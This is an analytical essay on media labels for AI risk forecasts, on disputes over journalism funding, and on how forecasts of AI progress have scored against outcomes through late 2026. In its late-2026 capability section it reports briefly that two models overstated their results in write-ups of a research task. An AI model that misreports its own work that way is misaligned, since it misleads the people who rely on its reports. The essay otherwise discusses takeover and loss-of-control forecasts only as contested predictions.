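The argument is that politicians and the public have limited attention, and that extinction, a gripping subject, takes more than its share. This leaves less for harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, underpaid work and surveillance. Bareis and colleagues state the premise about limited attention explicitly, saying that resources spent on one imagined future must come from another future or from a present problem.

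Attention is limited, but interest in one topic can also draw attention to another. Bristow and colleagues describe a feud between two caricatured camps: "Ethics", which cares about present social harms, and "Alignment", which cares about losing control of powerful AI. They report that people disagree about whether the camps compete for resources, and that both camps support many of the same policies, such as stronger oversight of AI companies. Their account of who insulted whom is hard to check because they withheld some references to protect individuals.

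*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, offers some evidence from British newspapers. Horváthová searched for articles about AI as a threat to humanity's existence from the six months after ChatGPT's launch. She kept 196 of the 423 results, from 33 newspapers, and most of those articles mentioned the threat only in passing. She then read five closely. Their writers tended to quote somebody famous on extinction and then change the subject. The Scottish *Herald* article moved from a meeting between the prime minister and AI executives about an "existential threat" to disinformation and the prospects of Scotland's life sciences industry. The *Daily Mail* article went from killer machines to lost jobs, schools and privacy.

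This looks like the opposite of crowding out, since the frightening topic brought readers to the everyday ones. Horváthová thinks instead that the scare replaces harder questions about who owns AI and who profits from it, and only one of the five writers questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Five articles are too few to settle this, and she says she came to the project as an opponent of talk about distant AI futures.

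The 27-country study also gives the distraction argument little support, since everyday harms came up far more often than extinction in its articles. But a count of articles would not show whether extinction crowded out those harms on front pages or in ministers' schedules. It also can't show whether stories about extinction lower people's concern for present harms, which researchers have since tested in experiments.

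Writers who call extinction talk a distraction also assume, often without saying so, that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. If the chance were one in ten, extinction would deserve a great deal of attention, and people who take that view compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The likelihood is itself in dispute, and Bristow and colleagues call this disagreement one of the root differences between the camps.

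None of this has much bearing on timeline forecasts, because a forecast that AI will do most office work by 2028 is itself a forecast of near-term harm, at least for office workers.

### Panic

According to the panic argument, frightening stories attract readers, so newsrooms publish more of them than the facts warrant. In a later Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt reports that a *Guardian* piece on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on best cases. She says an essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. She also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which 13% concerned positive uses of AI. Horváthová reports that 37% of the headlines in the same study warned of impending danger.

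The reporters whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed offered several explanations. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* pointed to a general human bias toward bad news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that a story congratulating a company holds nobody to account. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of films about murderous robots. Karen Hao, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, said people fear what AI will do later because they can see the harm it does now, which would make the fear a response to evidence rather than a panic.

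Readers' appetite for fear explains how much of it the press prints, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. Hurricanes also sell newspapers, and a critic would have to know that the storm was weak to call the coverage a panic.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, try to supply a more careful concept. They define a technopanic as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. Unlike a moral panic, a technopanic need not be out of proportion to the threat, so an intense response to a real danger would count as well. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly. They then list telltale signs of panic in a piece of writing:

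- quasi-religious language about godlike powers or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology
- demands for sweeping government control
- silence about the costs of such control

These warnings about style and policy are useful, but a forecaster to whom they all apply could still be right about what AI will do in 2027.

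The definition of "AI doomer" in Techdirt has a similar gap. It was a response to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, who asked whether he was a doomer if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that machine-made misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt drew up six criteria and added a seventh from Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst. They describe a doomer as someone who makes up extinction scenarios, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, wants AI stopped, believes that only they and a few others can stop it, asks frightened people for money, and ignores trade-offs. A person must meet all seven criteria, so by this definition Marcus was not a doomer, but Harris and Yudkowsky were.

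Two of the seven criteria, invented scenarios and missing evidence, make a doomer wrong by definition. A critic has to show that a forecast is false before applying the label, so the label can't be evidence that it is false. The criteria also exclude Altman, who was building the technology and not asking for it to be stopped, although he is the first example in an article about "AI doomers". None of the seven concerns a timeline or a record of past predictions.

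Critics of panic can exaggerate too. Weiss-Blatt summarized Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* as a demand that data centers "should be bombed", which suggests bombing data centers in general. Yudkowsky had proposed an international ban on large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by an airstrike on a "rogue datacenter" outside the agreement. The 2024 paper quotes this extreme proposal at length, including its conditions.

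### Missing evidence

Bareis and colleagues give the most developed version of the complaint that there is nothing to test. In September 2024, they searched two large academic journal databases for papers on AI and existential risk. After they removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit, 81 remained, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

The reviewers hold that forecasts of AI beyond human control can't be proved or disproved, only judged by how plausible their assumptions are, and they find those assumptions weak. Many papers define the dangerous AI by properties such as consciousness without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Almost none discusses the chips, money, energy or politics that AI depends on. Many still estimate the probability of losing control of AI, and the reviewers think these numbers make guesswork look precise. They conclude that policymakers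 need not prioritize such scenarios.

The complaint about missing conditions is valid for the papers reviewed, but it doesn't easily apply to the forecasts at the centre of the public argument. Aschenbrenner's essays, which do deal with computing power, were ineligible because they appeared outside academic journals, and *AI 2027* came out after the search. The review also describes its findings mostly as "many" or "a considerable proportion", so it is hard to tell how common each fault is.

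The claim by Bareis and colleagues that these forecasts are untestable also conflicts with their praise for an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in their sample. Thorstad cites slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion. If those trends count against the hypothesis, faster hardware growth or rising productivity would count in its favour, so evidence can bear on it.

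The review cites some forecasts with dates: a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, a researcher who put the chance of AGI "within the next few years" at 5%, and another who argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. These forecasts differ considerably in how soon and how well anyone can check them.

An invented pair of forecasters shows how. Ann gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 and Ben gives 1%. An observer starts out trusting them equally. If 2035 arrives without a catastrophe, Ann had given that outcome 80% and Ben 99%, so the observer should now favour Ben by only about 55 to 45. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to keep score. (Weiss-Blatt asked whether doomers would ever admit to being wrong if the apocalypse failed to arrive. A reader asked whether she would admit it if it did, and another answered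 that she couldn't, because everyone would be dead.)

Suppose that Ann gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do a precisely defined job by 2028, and Ben gives 5%. The observer should favour Ann by about 91 to 9 if AI can do the job by then, and Ben by about 66 to 34 if it can't. The observer therefore learns more from one capability forecast with a date and a definition than a decade without a catastrophe would reveal about the catastrophe forecast, and a forecaster can make dozens of these capability forecasts. People have since checked several of them against events.

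The complaint that these forecasts can't be tested is much stronger against a bare P(doom) than against a timeline, though it partly applies to timelines too. Bareis and colleagues cite Yudkowsky as suggesting that clear signs of AGI may appear only within two years of its arrival. If so, a lack of signs today is weak evidence against AGI arriving in three years, and a forecaster who believes this should name an earlier milestone that could prove the forecast wrong. For catastrophe forecasts, researchers can test the intermediate steps. Bristow and colleagues mention studies of how far current AI raises the risk of bioterrorism, and projects in which opponents work together to find the assumptions they disagree on.

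The reviewers apply "alarmist" to narratives in the papers, to claims by Silicon Valley figures about AI's capabilities, and to the framing of a California bill. The word fits badly with their own view that nobody can prove or disprove the danger. They can fairly say that a forecast without support goes beyond the evidence, but "alarmist" also suggests that the danger is smaller than stated, and their view gives them no basis for suggesting that.

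They also group people oddly. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to the US vice president with moving the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking, even though Andreessen wrote an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*.

### Funding

The newest of the five arguments concerns who pays the reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, gives grants for stories about AI and pays the salaries of its fellows, early-career journalists who work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and *The Guardian*. A grants database, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists about $26 million in donations to the Center. About 89% of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on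 the dangers of AI.

The dispute became public through an NBC News story in the autumn of 2025, which reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, had given money to the Tarbell Center. NBC added a disclosure, and was right to, because the Institute was a subject of the article. According to the database, the Institute provided about 0.6% of the Center's funding.

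Dossier's unsigned article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked the Center more broadly. The figure is the Center's average payment for each article it supports. The article called the Center an influence operation for "the AI panic camp", but admitted that no public memo shows the Center giving orders to reporters. It argued instead that a funder uses editorial power before anyone writes a word, by deciding which pitches get thousands of dollars and which get nothing. The commentator Stephen Downes made the same point about the choice of fellows.

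The Center's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that the Center never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an earlier critical article, quotes the Center's statement that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Dossier reports that under the grant rules, a panel of judges scores the pitches, staff make the final choice when the judges disagree, donors take no part, and staff do not see stories before publication. The Center also runs its own publication, Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* page names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and claims the same independence.

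The selection argument is sound, but it shows only that the money could affect coverage. A donor can shift coverage by choosing among applicants, and a firewall around the editing doesn't prevent that. To show that the money did have an effect, someone would have to compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, and neither Dossier nor Downes offers such a comparison. Tani, who has doubts about the arrangement, found that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic fits poorly with the critics' emphasis on Moskovitz's stake in that company.

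Tani still thought that editors should hesitate before taking in journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. The Center has since pledged to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported in October in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grant was $480,000 for a National Public Radio video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

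Even if the money does bias coverage, "doomer dispatch" is a strange name for a story about legal threats. The NBC article reported on a company's conduct, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone believes about superintelligence. Dossier's writer stretched "doomer", a word for people who expect catastrophe, to cover reporters who investigate AI companies.

### Which side used which word

People who follow this debate often assume that critics of the AI industry use the word "hype" and its defenders use "doomer". The pieces discussed here allow a rough test of that assumption.

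| Piece | Word | Target | Attitude to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna, *Scientific American*, 2023 | "Hype" | Extinction warnings | Critical |
| Bareis and colleagues, 2026 | "Hype", "alarmist" | Extinction research, company heads | Critical |
| Wong, *The Atlantic*, 2023 | "Doomerism" | Extinction warnings | Critical |
| Marche, *The Guardian*, 2023 | "Doomerism" | Extinction warnings as advertising | Critical |
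| Techdirt, 2023 | "Doomer" | Campaigners, Altman | Defends the technology, mocks OpenAI's marketing |
| Freethink, 2025 or later | "Doomer" | Campaigners and their donors | Favourable to companies that build AI |
| Dossier, 2025 or later | "Doomer" | Tarbell Center and its donors | Favourable, except to Anthropic |

The claim about "hype" holds in this small, hand-picked set. Bristow and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the Ethics camp rejects AI hype and the Alignment camp thinks much of the excitement is justified. The defenders in the table prefer to call the same warnings "panic", perhaps because "hype" would also disparage the products.

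Some writers who attacked talk of AI doom, including Wong and the novelist Stephen Marche, were criticizing the industry rather than defending it. In *The Guardian* in May 2023, Marche called talk of human extinction silly and a distraction. Horváthová, who chose his column as one of her five articles, summarizes it as an attack on "doomerism" as a form of advertising by technology companies. Both cases involve "doomerism", which refers to the talk, while the industry's defenders write about "doomers", the people. This difference fits the motives each side alleges. Critics of OpenAI think its executives use doom as a sales pitch and may not believe it, while the industry's defenders think the campaigners do believe it and want to stop the work.

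Reporters used "doomerism" without obviously taking a side. In July 2023 *The New York Times* ran Roose's profile of Anthropic under the headline "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism", applying the term to a company that was itself rapidly developing AI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues point out that the profile appeared on the day Anthropic released a new chatbot.

Both defenders of innovation and critics of the AI industry's power have used "alarmist" for much the same kind of warning. ITIF did so in 2015, and Bareis and colleagues and Horváthová did so a decade later.

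Few working reporters seem to have explained in print why they use these words or why they gave them up. Weiss-Blatt's article in Freethink comes closest to a recent defence, and her reasons have changed since 2023. The seven criteria were mostly about what a doomer says and wants. The later article identifies doomers as the members and donors of two overlapping movements. One is rationality, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. The other is effective altruism, whose members try to work out where money does the most good. She now advises journalists to explain who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work, rather than denounce every claim from these movements.

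That is better advice than the playbook's, and reporters could apply it to optimists too. But it ties the word to a social network that doesn't divide into the two camps she describes. She writes that optimists build AI while doomsayers try to stop them, but in the same article she quotes the head of LessWrong, who claims that its ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

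Tani has not used the word. In his two reports on the Tarbell Center, he calls its backers "AI critics" and describes the Center as "close to the AI safety movement". He thus tells readers where the money comes from without judging the forecasts.

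## How forecasts of fast and slow progress have scored

Enough forecasts of AI capabilities have now come due for people to grade them, but most of the graders had a stake in the results. *AI 2027* was graded by the team that wrote it, and the organisers of a large forecasting tournament graded their own participants. People who grade their own work can influence the result even if they are honest, because they decide which predictions to count and how to average them.

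A raw count of hits is also hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% fully came true. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. Scorecards are more useful when they compare real progress with a predicted speed, or outcomes with stated probabilities.

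### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each of 15 numerical predictions, it estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the predicted speed. A multiplier of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

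Company valuations are a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion by June. OpenAI was worth that much as of October. Two months of predicted progress took about six, so on this crude count the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

The scenario did better on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Its worst miss on coding was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

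On a second measure of coding, the score depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. At 80% reliability, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecasting-model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the writers originally published, in a graph that contained an error. Critics can reasonably hold forecasters to the graph they published, but the corrected curve is probably the better guide to future progress.

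The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a member of the scenario's team explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. The team's curve had started too high, so real progress had further to go to match it.

The graders averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. They summarised this as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Those figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The graders considered computing power less informative than measures of what AI can do, so they led with the lower figure. Their reason is sensible, and leading with the lower figure makes it harder to accuse them of flattering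 themselves.

The graders may have been more generous with predictions without numbers, most of which they judged to be on pace. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders admitted that the real gap between the top American companies was closer to zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade a lead without naming the leader. The scenario also predicted no more chatbot scandals as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except where users provoked them. A chatbot later called itself "MechaHitler". The graders called this a potential counterexample but left open how much it should count, because users had partly prompted it.

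*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier and more favorable assessment from outside the project, was posted in autumn 2025. It found that everything the scenario predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September, putting progress "weeks, not months" behind. But the scenario had been published only about five months before August, so five months of predicted progress took about six. That is 0.83 times the predicted pace, and at that rate a milestone predicted to be two years away would arrive almost five months late.

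### What the pace implies for the takeoff

The scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, spanned 2027, or about 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress stays at a constant fraction of the predicted pace, dividing those months by that fraction gives the new timing. At 0.65 of the predicted pace, for example, the takeoff would start about 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65).

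| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as written) | 21 months: January 2027 | 33 months: January 2028 |
| 0.65 | 32 months: December 2027 | 51 months: July 2029 |
| 0.75 | 28 months: August 2027 | 44 months: December 2028 |
| 0.9 | 23 months: March 2027 | 37 months: May 2028 |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive about a year and a half later than the scenario describes, which is still far earlier than 2060 forecasts. But dividing the timeline by 0.65 assumes that the scenario is right about everything except speed, so it can't show whether one of the steps is impossible.

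A constant pace is also unlikely. The graders expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI that speeds up AI research would tend to make the takeoff earlier.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% to work out new dates. Part of the rise since February may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the bad miss on SWE-bench. Their biggest error was about public opinion, since a poll they had chosen showed no increase in the attention Americans paid to AI. They also doubted that China had merged its AI projects and given them priority, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026.

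### The November reversal

The forecast of a research speedup, which had scored badly in February, looked much better by the end of the year. METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

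Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was then speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is 1 plus four-fifths of the rise from 1 to roughly 1.9. This would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

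If METR's estimate is right, which is far from certain, the people most often accused of exaggerating the speed of AI progress had underestimated it on the measure that matters most for a takeoff. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. Four-fifths of that smaller rise would leave AI making progress about 1.3 times as fast, and much of the five-month lead would probably disappear.

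Outsiders can't check the estimate either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that they mattered.

The two results measure different things, so progress can be at 75% of the forecast pace overall and five months ahead on acceleration. But a score that moves from 17% to ahead of schedule in nine months mainly shows how little anyone knew about what it measured.

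### The 2022 tournament

The best comparison between groups of forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. They made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

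Both groups underestimated AI progress, the organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
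| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

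A superforecaster who gave the average probability of 9.7% scores (0.097 − 1)², or 0.82, and an expert at 24.6% scores (0.246 − 1)², or 0.57. The stricter method, scoring the four outcomes separately and then averaging, gives 0.82 and 0.58. Both groups did much worse than a forecaster who said 50% every time, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

All four outcomes also happened, and anyone who gives high odds to every advance will score well on a list of advances that occurred. If each group had applied its average probability to a long list of possible advances, including many that never came, the experts would have earned the better Brier score only if more than about 17% of the advances happened. That is the midpoint between the superforecasters' average of 9.7% and the experts' 24.6%.

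Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, with a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. Both made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts were also further off on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and for AI that expectation happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

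The typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. It would have failed on AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. This is some support for Aschenbrenner's method of extrapolating past growth, at least over a few years.

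### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The tournament's experts were a mixed group, while the respondents to a survey AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 were much closer to the people critics call doomers. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to grade the respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025.

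The last column below divides the actual gain by the gain the median respondent predicted, which is roughly equivalent to the pace multiplier. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score during the survey, the starting figure includes that increase.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
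| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

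Respondents overestimated AI performance on SWE-bench, as *AI 2027* had, and were about right or too cautious on the other four benchmarks. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents and *AI 2027* also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimate how much everybody else does.

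Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from underestimating the chance that the danger rating for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would rise.

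Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. People with long timelines can therefore forecast next year's benchmark scores well. They can expect the scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, holds roughly this view.

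### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fewer firm results. A forum member graded them in mid-2026 in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The post marked the central claim, that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, as "Open". Coding agents were strong, but nobody had demonstrated AI doing research from start to finish by itself. The forecast of a formal American government project to build AGI was also open, because its deadline had not passed. The forecasts of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence were pending.

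Aschenbrenner overestimated AI revenue. He sketched an annualized figure of about $100 billion, but the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. Reports that spring put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $25 billion and Anthropic's at nearly $20 billion.

AI companies' revenue was therefore slightly above the forecast in *AI 2027*, far above the one in the AI Digest survey and well below the one in *Situational Awareness*. A columnist could show that AI had exceeded or fallen short of expectations by choosing which forecast to cite. "Short timelines" is also too broad a category to grade, because Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both took AGI by 2027 seriously, but Kokotajlo's revenue forecast was much closer.

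### Forecasts of slow progress

Sceptics' forecasts also need a date, a definition and a grade based on their original wording. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies who asked in 2023 whether he was a doomer, published a list of 25 predictions for 2025. He was confident that AGI would not arrive that year, which was right. He was also confident that companies would hype AI agents endlessly while the agents remained unreliable outside narrow uses. That was mostly right, though one of those uses, coding, turned out to be large. With less confidence, he predicted that the big AI companies' valuations might start to fall, but OpenAI's rose by two-thirds between April and October.

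His two correct predictions do little to distinguish him from his opponents. *AI 2027* also has no AGI in 2025, and it describes that year's agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. The two sides disagreed about what would follow, so judging who is right requires questions on which they gave clearly different odds.

A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 made a dated forecast of slow progress and got it badly wrong. Another question that tests such forecasts may have been resolved in November 2026. In the late summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey series run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a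 million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and an AI helped to prove it about 14 months later. Unless the panel's rules require the Clay Institute to have paid the prize, the answer is yes and the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, which looks respectable but doesn't account for how early the proof came. If the panel's 60% had been spread evenly over the years to 2040, it would have implied only about a 5% chance of a solution by November 2026.

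Some of the people who underestimated AI were worried about it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration either. Mowshowitz, a commentator who had expected one, was unimpressed by their surprise because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it publicly for months. His complaint is fair, but critics who suspect companies of hype had a reason to want outside confirmation.

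The expert panel has since become less sceptical. In spring 2026 it again rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported in June that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average had risen over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which makes sense if they had more to correct. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

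### AI ability in late 2026

AI has recently made its most impressive advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the computer-checked proof the next day. A forecast that "AI can't do original mathematics" would now have to be graded wrong.

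AI has been much weaker at research where nobody can quickly check the answer. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

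In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

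METR found a similar split. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check. But when models designed new AI tests, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

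In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports having expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's older tests, but they seem to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's own work, time horizons are only a third to half as long as on METR's tests. So a model that METR rates at ten hours might finish a 200-hour project if success is easy to check, but only manage ordinary company tasks of three to five hours.

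People who expected fast progress were right, or too cautious, about tasks with checkable answers, while those who expected AI to struggle with judgement have been right so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with Epoch's findings, because AI can speed up research overall by doing the parts that are easy to check while people choose the direction. However, the estimate makes "AI can't do a researcher's job" a weaker argument against a takeoff than it was a year ago.

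### What nobody can grade yet

The forecasts most often labelled "hype", "doomer" or "alarmist" have not yet come due. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 comes due within months, though Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticised it as imprecise and argued that it would probably fail. Aschenbrenner's forecast comes due at the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning one that a company would rather rely on than on the best human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that this could happen but puts the chance under 50%.

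Slow forecasts will take longer to grade. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute will count an AI as AGI only if it outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel agrees that it exists. A company could therefore announce AGI in 2028 without resolving this forecast.

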